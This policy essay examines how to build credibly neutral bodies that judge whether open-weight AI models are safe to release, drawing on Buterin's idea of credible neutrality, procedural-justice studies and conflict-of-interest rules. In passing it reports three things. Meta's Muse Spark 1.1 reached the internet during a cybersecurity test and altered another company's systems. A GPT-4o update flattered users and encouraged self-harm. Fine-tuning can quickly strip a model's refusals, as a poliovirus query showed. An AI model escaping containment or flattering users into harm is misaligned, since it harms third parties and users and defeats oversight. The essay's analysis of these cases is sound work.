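# Institutional designs for credibly neutral AI risk assessment bodies

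## Open-weight release and who judges its risks today

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a release "open" withhold the training data and much of the code.

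Some policymakers and researchers want models checked before their weights are published. Under one kind of proposal, a developer could publish the weights of a very capable model only if an outside assessor judged that its dangerous capabilities fell below a set threshold. Many open-weight developers suspect that such an assessor would favour closed-model companies or keep moving the threshold. Designing an assessor they could accept is largely an institutional problem, and drug regulators, product certifiers and financial auditors have all faced versions of it.

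### What publishing the weights allows, and why nobody can undo it

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can fine-tune it by training it further on data they choose. Researchers can also study its internal workings. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, made independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its time. Özcan and colleagues report that in mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models.

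A developer can roll back or switch off a closed model after release, but cannot do this to copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, the company could have posted a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines. In June 2026, The Next Web reports, Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide, including Claude Fable 5, after a US export-control order aimed at specific AI models.

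Safeguards do not reliably survive publication either. Some, such as filters that scan requests and answers, run outside the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Others train the model to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Casper and colleagues note that users have already made thousands of such modified text models, and that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that removing safeguards may take only minutes. His example is a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic and got an answer. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked, which makes it hard to judge how alarming the example is.

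Governments could partly limit the use of a dangerous open model. MacCarthy argues that a ban could cover the platforms that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, which would push the model out of ordinary use. Casper and colleagues agree that withdrawing a service makes a model much less accessible, but they see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. A ban would therefore restrict businesses and casual users far more effectively than it would restrict the person the assessor is most worried about.

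A company can therefore reverse a mistaken decision to withhold its weights, but not a mistaken decision to publish them. But Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months, so even a few months' delay could use up much of a model's useful life. They suggest staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

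### How a release judgment works, step by step

Before a company publishes a capable model's weights, someone must decide which harms to look for. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the usual candidates, but people can disagree about what belongs on the list and how specifically to define each harm. "Helps with biological weapons" could mean helping a novice follow a known recipe or helping a trained virologist design something new. A model might be harmless by one definition and worrying by the other.

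Next the assessor measures capability. Testers ask the model questions, set it practical tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, or compare how well people do with and without its help. This is the most scientific part of the assessment, but the score depends on how many attempts testers give the model, which tools they let it use, and how hard they work to bring out its best performance. A written virology test is also a poor measure of whether somebody could do the laboratory work, so the assessor has to decide how far a test result counts as evidence about the real harm.

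Users can modify an open-weight model, so an assessor must estimate what a determined user could add to it. Casper and colleagues call for tampering evaluations, in which testers fine-tune or otherwise alter the model and then measure it again. With enough data and effort, they write, a user can undo any model's safeguards, so the best a defence can do is make the work burdensome. An assessor must therefore assume an attacker with a certain budget, skill and patience, and a finding that the model is safe holds only for that assumed attacker. Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the evidence on this method is mixed. Several studies that Casper and colleagues review found that it sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, while another found one version of it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

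Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The idea is sensible, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equivalent for free. Closed-model companies also reason this way. When Anthropic became subject to the June export-control order, it objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web.

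The risk an open model adds depends on what the baseline includes. An open model that merely matches existing closed models adds little if they count, but may add a lot if they are excluded because their owners can monitor users and cut them off. The baseline also rises with each release. Under a rule that allows any model adding less than one unit of risk, ten models that each add 0.9 units would all pass, and together they would add nine. An assessor who compares each release with what was available the day before will never see that total, while one who compares it with what was available on a fixed date will eventually block models that change almost nothing.

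Finally, the assessor applies the threshold. Someone must already have decided how much added risk is too much and whether benefits to defenders offset it. The risk estimate will be a range, so there must also be a rule for when its middle is below the threshold but its upper end is above it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer will block many more models than putting it on the assessor. Two competent and honest assessors could run identical tests and disagree about whether a model should be published, so better testing alone would not settle whom to trust.

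### Who makes the judgment now

Developers mostly judge the risks of releasing their own models' weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a company should publish the weights of an advanced model, so one company can freely release a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is bound even by its own rules. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its then most advanced open-weight series without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

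Developers sometimes invite outsiders to take part in risk testing, as OpenAI did for parts of its testing of gpt-oss. Governments can also test models. In the United States, the main body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology at the Department of Commerce. AI Law Wiki (2026) records that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to stop a release. It can test an open-weight model without permission once the weights are public, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

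CAISI may also no longer be allowed to publish its assessments. White House officials told it to stop in June 2026, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The reported reason was a new executive order that moved the centre of federal testing towards the security agencies. The Standing is a news tracker, which is a rather weak source for such a large claim.

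### The White House framework of August 2026

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

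The other task was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so it gives developers no way to appeal a designation.

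The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials took a group of large companies through the text. The public knows its contents only through people who were briefed, and most of the detail comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day:

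- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access to it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office runs it.
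- Open models are outside the framework, which adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are out.

Three people familiar with the policy gave the same account of the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Reports differ on its scope. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes it as covering open-weight models made by US companies, while other reports describe it as covering open models in general. The difference may be small in practice, because Chinese laboratories were never likely to join a voluntary scheme. The administration has considered separate tools for Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official advisory against their use, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

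Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy finds it senseless that publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the testing that the older one needed.

The White House has not published the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph it and have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source in that article described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

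On the same day, 28 groups from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to release the text. They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential. But they objected that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported a day later that the framework was still unpublished. It appears to have remained unpublished in early December 2026, although a secret text could change without outsiders noticing.

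### The dispute over open weights

The framework came out during a dispute over open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Reports followed that some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open weights at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that a developer cannot revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse after release. OpenAI warned chiefly about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and said it supported openness within a national framework that it did not spell out.

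Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that safety rules of this kind could amount to regulatory capture by making it harder for competitors to release models. Researchers worried about losing access to Chinese open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that this would be a "big problem for doing research" because scientists can modify and study these models more freely than closed ones.

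The main statement from supporters of open weights was Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories within three days, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 by early August. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that they also bring competition, lower costs and customers' control over their own data. It also defends open weights on safety grounds, arguing that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

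Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement of Anthropic's position. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones, alongside tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He accepted much of the letter but not its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expected the reverse in biology, because an attacker might act quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and deliver.

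The two sides are closer than the accusations suggest. Hardly anyone in the exchange defended a general ban, and Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that open weights bring real benefits and risks. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question, and the answer may well be different for software, where defenders can patch flaws, than for disease. Commercial interests don't reliably predict which side a participant took. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed the letter late. Nvidia, which campaigned for open models, sells the chips that run them. These interests are a reason to examine each side's evidence more closely, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

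Open-weight release does make it difficult to find a judge. If testing becomes mandatory, as Amodei wants, somebody must carry out the five steps above. Open-weight developers have two fears about that assessor, the first being that it will be biased. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories already worry that customers will drift towards "government-approved" closed models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that these laboratories were largely absent from the August preview. An assessor could also be biased in favour of open-weight developers. The NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about which models are covered, and he wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, according to *Top cyber official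 wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov, 2026).

The other fear is that the threshold will move. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Such a change may be justified, since a threshold should respond to new evidence. But a company starting an expensive training run today cannot find out, before its model is ready to publish, what the current threshold is, who might move it, or what evidence would justify moving it.

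## What makes a risk assessor credibly neutral

Credible neutrality concerns what a suspicious outsider can observe about a risk assessor, including the procedure it follows, who may change that procedure, and how much discretion the people running it have. Open-weight developers who fear a biased assessor can examine these features, but they cannot observe its motives.

### Buterin's definition and rules

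Vitalik Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design alone that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. A mechanism, in his sense, is a procedure that turns information from many people into a decision and gives them a reason to take part honestly, such as an auction or an election. A blockchain's rule of paying a fixed reward to anyone who adds a new block of transactions is a credibly neutral mechanism. Deciding to pay Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code would not be credibly neutral, even if he deserved them.

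A fair mechanism is not credibly neutral if people cannot tell that it is fair. Buterin adds that participants must also see that everyone else recognizes its fairness, because each wants to know the others won't abandon the mechanism the next day. Similarly, a laboratory that withholds a model's weights may lose customers to one that publishes, so its willingness to accept an assessor's refusal to approve a release depends partly on whether it expects competitors to accept such refusals.

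One of Buterin's examples is awkward for anyone designing an assessor. He counts a 20-year patent for any invention as credibly neutral, but not a committee that a government appoints to divide $1 billion among people trying to cure cancer. Most proposed assessors look more like the committee. He does treat neutrality as a matter of degree, since even fixed blockchain rewards favour people with cheap electricity, and he gives four rules for getting closer to it:

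- Do not write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.
- Make the rules public, and let anyone verify that the operators follow them.
- Keep the mechanism simple.
- Do not change it too often.

### Applying the rules to an assessor

Buterin's ban on naming people is easy to apply to AI risk assessment. A release threshold should apply to any model with a given capability, whoever trained it. Drafters can still target a company without naming it, for instance by setting a size limit just below its model and just above its rival's. The ban on naming outcomes is much harder to apply. Buterin wants outcomes to emerge from what participants do, as when customers stop buying a bad product and its maker goes bankrupt. But waiting to see which models help people spread a disease would be too dangerous, so somebody has to decide in advance that this outcome is unacceptable, and the choice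 of harms will burden some developers more than others.

Open execution would mean publishing the tests, the scoring rules and the results, so that another team could repeat the assessment. But a public test of knowledge about biological weapons may show attackers what to look for, and developers can train a model to fail questions they have already seen. Buterin allows the inputs to stay private and suggests cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that an assessor added up the scores correctly, but not that the questions were good or that a virologist was right to think the answers would help in a laboratory.

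Buterin values simplicity because complicated rules leave room to hide favours. Someone choosing among fifty interacting settings can probably find a combination that produces the result they want, but it is hard to target a narrow group with only one or two. A capability assessment has many settings, including the number of attempts testers allow, the attacker's assumed budget and the baseline for marginal risk. An assessor who wanted to block a model could assume a larger budget for the attacker. A limit on the computing power used in training would be far simpler and fairly easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. It also creates what AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls a regulatory cliff, where open developers who pass an arbitrary limit face uncertain liability and no clear way to comply.

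Frequent changes are suspect because whoever amends a rule already knows who will gain from the amendment. Buterin borrows the idea of a veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. The older a rule is, the less its writers could have known about who would benefit from it today, and each amendment reduces that protection. An assessor could apply this idea by changing its threshold only on fixed dates, and only for models whose training starts later. But if researchers discover in March that a cheap technique restores a model's dangerous knowledge, it would be reckless to wait until the next scheduled date in January.

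A threshold can also move without anyone amending it, because each release raises the baseline for marginal risk. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this comparison ties the decision to a baseline that keeps changing.

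Credible neutrality fits risk assessment poorly mainly because assessment depends on expert judgment. An algorithm gives the same answer whoever runs it, but two virologists can disagree about the same results, and neither could write down every step of their reasoning. Designers cannot remove that judgment, but they can narrow it and make it visible, for example by asking experts to vote on one written question and publish their reasons.

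Buterin would not necessarily reject an assessor on these grounds. He criticises the view that people should act only when they can be completely neutral, and says that a mechanism must also solve the problem it is for. Where no neutral mechanism exists yet, he would accept an imperfect one with safeguards such as spending limits, expiry dates and a way for participants to leave. Limits and expiry dates suit an assessor well, since a legislature could confine it to a short list of harms and let its powers lapse unless renewed. A right to leave is harder to grant, because an adverse judgment would not bind a developer who could leave to avoid it.

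### How credible neutrality differs from related qualities

Several other qualities are easy to confuse with credible neutrality, and an assessor can have one without the rest.

| Quality | Meaning | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Judgments match the real risk | Compare them with later evidence, if any appears |
| Independence | The assessor has no ties that give it a stake in the result | Read disclosures of income, shares and past jobs |
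| Impartiality | The assessor treats cases without bias | Compare its treatment of similar models from different developers |
| Balance | A membership rule stops any one interest from dominating a panel | Count the members by interest |
| Legitimacy | People widely believe that the assessor has the right to decide | Ask them |
| Credible neutrality | The design lets even a distrustful party see that the procedure favours no one | Read the rules and watch officials apply them |

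*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite 1996), a study of nursing-home inspections, also separates consistency, or treating different businesses alike, from accuracy and impartiality. An assessor who overestimates every model's danger by the same amount is consistent and impartial but inaccurate. Credible neutrality is therefore not enough to make an assessment useful, since a coin toss is credibly neutral but gives no information about a model's risk.

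Credible neutrality is different from legitimacy, though Buterin comes close to equating them when he describes a shared recognition of neutrality as a shared notion of legitimacy. A private laboratory could run its tests openly without anyone thinking it had the right to stop a release, and a court can remain legitimate even when a losing party doubts the judge's neutrality.

If an assessor keeps its methods secret, as the classified thresholds in the White House framework would roughly require, a developer whose model is refused can't tell whether the assessor is honest or corrupt. This is true even if the assessor's judgments are accurate and its staff have no ties to any company. A track record would be of limited help. Outsiders can test the weights of an open model that was wrongly approved and may find the mistake, but the weights of a wrongly refused model stay private, so nobody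 outside can show that it was harmless. Open-weight developers are therefore right to worry that secrecy protects unnecessary refusals better than unwise approvals.

A panel without financial conflicts may still not be neutral if its members all think alike. Suppose nine academics with no shares or consulting income all believe that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. They are independent, and might treat every company alike, but whoever chose them largely chose the verdict, which builds a specific outcome into the mechanism. Agreement alone does not prove bias, since experts can agree because the evidence is strong, as astronomers do that the Earth orbits the Sun. Shared views about how much risk to accept are more troubling than shared views about what a model can do, because evidence cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

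Now suppose that three members of a panel work for closed-model companies, three work for open-weight developers and three represent safety groups. No group has a majority, but six of the nine members have money at stake. A suspicious developer may well trust this panel more than the academics, because it can see which way each member leans and its own side is represented. However, the panel could be less accurate if members vote for their employers' interests and settle on a compromise. The six industry members could also agree on a lax threshold that suits them all, so the panel may be credibly neutral between open and closed companies but not between the industry and the public.

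The hardest case is a uniform rule that burdens open-weight models more than closed ones. Suppose every model's risk, after counting its safeguards, must stay below the same threshold. A closed model might pass because its developer can filter requests and suspend users, while an open model with identical capabilities fails because nobody can recall it. AI Frontiers objects that such frameworks put open developers at an inherent legal disadvantage, but acknowledges that access restrictions and filters measurably lower risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule is not biased if its unequal burden reflects a real difference in risk. But a developer can reasonably demand that the assessor also count the risks peculiar to closed models, such as theft of the weights or faults that outsiders cannot detect, because a rule that counted only the weaknesses of open release would favour closed models even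 if it applied to everyone.

### The argument for a neutral assessor

The case for making an assessor credibly neutral, and not merely competent, depends on four premises:

1. Some open-weight releases are dangerous enough that the developer should withhold the weights.
2. An assessor can identify those releases beforehand.
3. Open-weight developers resist assessment mainly because they distrust the assessor.
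4. Developers would accept adverse judgments from an assessor that was visibly fair.

If all four hold, an assessor could stop dangerous releases largely with the consent of the companies it restrains.

Some critics oppose gatekeeping of AI models, however fair the gatekeeper. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can also prevent harm by controlling dangerous materials, banks by blocking payments, and security companies by fixing software. Gatekeeping has drawbacks even when the gatekeeper makes no mistakes. If open models must remain less capable than the best closed models, people will have to rent the most capable AI from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt it.

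The article supports this by claiming that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim dates from August 2025 and is now the weakest part of the case. Open models such as Kimi K3 have since become much more capable. The premise requires only that some release will eventually be too dangerous, and a developer cannot wait for proof and then withdraw the weights. The argument about other defences is stronger. If DNA companies reliably screened every order, a model that explained how to obtain a pathogen would add less risk, so an assessor should take those defences into account.

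AI Frontiers opposes the veto but would still let governments require developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI and document their decision. A credibly neutral assessor could therefore be useful even to people who oppose such vetoes, since they too need an evaluation they can believe.

People who accept a gate may still disagree about how much risk to tolerate. Suppose everyone agrees that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. One person would publish the model because they think it will save more than 100 lives through medical research. Another would refuse because societies may not recover from catastrophes, which they therefore give extra weight. They may also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. AI Frontiers calls for restrictions to rest on estimates that reach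 a minimum level of confidence, whereas a cautious assessor might see low confidence as a reason to wait. Tests can't settle these disagreements, but a legislature could set the tolerance and leave the assessor to apply it. That would at least leave the political choice to people whom voters can remove.

An assessor's refusal does not bind developers outside its jurisdiction. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable evaluations. If an American assessor had blocked gpt-oss, it would have delayed the spread of those capabilities by weeks and burdened only the American developer. A refusal is more useful when foreign developers are further behind, because defenders have more time to prepare. An assessor could let each refusal lapse once a comparable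 model is freely available anywhere. That would be fairer to the developer, but the least careful laboratory in the world would then set the standard for release.

Dangerous releases are hard to identify, both because testing is difficult and because even a fairly good test can flag mostly harmless models when few are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 models are assessed and 10 are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones. If the assessor refused every flagged model, about 92% of its refusals would be mistakes, even if it was honest. Assessing only the most capable models would improve these odds, since more of them are likely to be dangerous, and so would testing every flagged model again more thoroughly. At present each developer judges its own release, which is also a poor arrangement. An assessor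 could easily improve on that and still not be accurate enough to deserve a veto.

Distrust of the assessor may not be the main reason developers resist risk thresholds. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use technology to influence the law. Its examples include open model releases, which companies can use to seek regulatory exemptions and to control how an ecosystem develops. If a developer opposes a threshold because releasing models openly is good for business, a fairer assessor will not remove that objection. Yew and Judge are equally sceptical of evaluations, which can steer regulators towards voluntary commitments and make the industry the authority on its own risks. Their argument therefore also applies to closed-model companies that favour testing. They do not claim that these practices protect no one.

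Developers' objections to an assessor probably reflect both commercial interest and distrust, in proportions that differ between a large company and a university group. One complaint in AI Frontiers, that emerging standards come mainly from closed-model practice, is clearly about fairness. A government could learn more by asking developers which design they would accept before it creates an assessor, since a developer who cannot name any acceptable design is not really objecting to bias.

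### Whether fair procedures make people accept bad results

The remaining premise is that developers would accept refusals from a visibly fair assessor. Researchers have tested it more than the other premises, though on people other than developers. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s. They distinguished control over a decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's own evidence and arguments.

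Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book describes an experiment in which participants were accused of business espionage in an invented case. Some faced an adversary trial, in which each side presents its own case, and others an inquisitorial one, in which a single investigator or judge gathers the facts. The experimenters also varied the verdict and whether the accused believed themselves guilty. Both participants and observers preferred the adversary trial. In another study, students in the United States, England, France and Germany did too. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that one could infer much about real courts from these results, because the subjects were students and the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of trial.

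The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later proposed a reason why people care about procedure even when it does not help them win. They argued that neutral and respectful treatment shows people that they are valued members of a group, and that being heard matters partly for this reason. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun 2005) reviews the large literature that followed. One study looked at civil cases in US federal courts in nine states, where litigants had to go through arbitration but could reject the award and go to trial. Their decision to accept depended more on how fair they thought the process was than on the size of the award. Other things equal, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance, compared with 0.20 for the size of the award.

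MacCoun also reports a comparison of 45 studies in which fair procedures typically mattered most to people who got poor results. This is encouraging, since a developer who has just been refused is in that position. But many of the field studies are correlational, and people may call a procedure fair because they liked the result.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tackled this problem with 27 experiments in Sweden and one further survey experiment. They changed the actual procedure and compared its effect with the effect of getting one's preferred decision. Eighteen of the experiments used written scenarios, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to charity or spend on a celebration, and randomly assigned the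 way each class would decide. These are four of the results, with larger numbers meaning a larger effect on willingness to accept the decision:

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect of the procedure | Effect of a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote or expert officials | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Being heard or not before experts decided | 118 students | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
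| A neutral or biased organiser of a vote | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or elected representatives | 1,001 adults | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

Overall, a favourable result had about twice the effect of the procedure. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, it also made the procedure seem fairer, which helps explain why studies of perceived fairness produce such strong results. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two further survey experiments in which people also thought decisions much more acceptable when they got their way.

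The experiments on being heard and on neutrality are the most relevant to an assessor. Students who could discuss the question before experts decided thought the process was fairer, but were no more willing to accept the decision. In the neutrality experiment, the organiser's neutrality did affect acceptance. The biased organiser made a class vote again to help the option that had lost, and open-weight developers fear that officials will move a threshold in a similar way. A single experiment with students is weak evidence, but it suggests that an assessor would gain more from rules that stop officials from changing the threshold to get their way than from another round of consultation.

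### How far the findings apply to AI companies

A pupil who loses a vote about a class party is in a very different position from a company that has spent a fortune training a model. Some of the arbitration research is more comparable. Makkai and Braithwaite describe the federal court study as one of corporate agents, and MacCoun reports that litigants in very high-stakes arbitration judged fairness much as people in small cases did. Professional representatives in tax audits also cared about dignified treatment, although the result mattered more to them than to the taxpayers. People still seem to care about procedure when money is at stake. But these litigants were mostly arguing over a sum, while an AI developer may be arguing over whether it can sell its main product.

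Makkai and Braithwaite's own study is the closest match to a regulated industry. Australian inspectors rated nursing homes against 31 standards and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers asked the homes' directors how fair the process had been. Directors' satisfaction with the regulatory system correlated strongly with perceived fairness (0.54) but only weakly with their homes' ratings at the second inspection (0.15). In the main analysis of 192 homes, however, overall perceived fairness did not predict whether compliance improved. The only component of fairness that did was the directors' sense that they had some control over the process. Praise from inspectors also predicted improvement, but fear of penalties did not.

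These results show that a company can be content with its regulator without changing its behaviour. They don't show that impartiality is unimportant, because hardly any of the directors doubted that the inspectors were impartial, so the study could not test what happens when many do. MacCoun describes a similar gap in a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or courts. Trust and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted decisions (0.46 and 0.32) far better than whether they complied with the law (0.12 and 0.06). An assessor of open weights needs compliance, because it fails in its purpose if a developer says the hearing was fair and publishes the weights anyway.

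Open-weight developers may also be hard to persuade. In *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) found in two experiments that expectations of bias play a key role in how people react to an authority from outside their own group. Many open-source developers would probably see a panel of government officials and former closed-laboratory staff as an outside authority. MacCoun cites related research in which people with strong moral convictions about the right result paid less attention to the procedure. Someone who regards open publication as a matter of freedom may reject any refusal, however carefully the assessor reached it.

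Unlike a student in an experiment, a company expects to return to the assessor, and so do its rivals, which gives it a reason to accept a bad result. A developer might accept losing this year if the same rules will bind a competitor next year, provided it believes that the assessor will apply them. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the long term, even if they do little to make a particular decision acceptable. This is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it. An assessor should expect affected developers to object to at least its first few refusals, and those with the most to lose may accept them only if the law requires it.

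Developers may accept an assessor even if it isn't neutral. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his or her client wanted her day in court, so the judge put on a robe, sat the plaintiff in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story. She then agreed to the settlement. An assessor could treat developers the same way, by giving them courteous hearings that never alter a decision. Developers would do better to judge it by things they can check, beginning with who pays its members and where they used to work.

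## Conflict-of-interest rules for assessors

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias someone's judgment, whether or not it does. Rules usually target the tie itself, because outsiders can check share ownership but not motives.

Most conflict-of-interest rules aim to stop experts from going easy on a company they have ties to, which could lead them to approve a dangerous model. Open-weight developers also worry that an assessor with ties to one of their competitors may reject a harmless model.

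### Ties, remedies and the shortage of experts

There are five main remedies for a conflict:

- Disclosure: the assessor reveals the tie and keeps working on the case.
- Recusal: the assessor steps aside from a particular decision.
- Divestment: the assessor sells the shares or ends the contract.
- A cooling-off period: the assessor waits for a set time between working for a company and assessing it, or the reverse.
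- Exclusion: people with the tie cannot serve at all.

They suit different ties, and each has a price when few people have the necessary expertise.

| Tie | How it could affect a decision | Suitable remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Shares in a closed-model company may fall if a strong open model appears | Divestment, with recusal until the sale | Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so some experts will decline to serve |
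| Fees | A consultant may favour a client | Ending the contract, then a cooling-off period | The assessor loses income and contact with current practice |
| Past employment | Loyalty or resentment may remain | Cooling-off period | The person's knowledge goes out of date while they wait |
| Job prospects | The assessor may try to please a future employer | Recusal during talks and a delay before taking the job | Fewer people will want to become assessors |
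| Family | A spouse's company may gain or lose | Recusal | The panel loses experts whose partners also work in AI |
| Donors | A funder may own AI shares or want a particular verdict | Disclosure of the funder's holdings, and several funders | Assessors may have few other sources of money |
| Future access | A harsh report may cost the assessor its next chance to test a model | A legal or contractual right of access | Companies must give up some control |
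| Shared ideology | Members may agree on the verdict before they see any tests | A panel with varied views | Some of the added members may know less |

The strictest rules cover shares, partly because shares are easy to count, but job prospects may matter more. Suppose an assessor owns $100,000 of shares in a closed-model company, and the price would fall by 2% if an open competitor came out. Blocking the competitor would save the assessor $2,000. If the assessor earns $150,000 and hopes for a $600,000 job at the same company, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth $4,500 in the first year alone.

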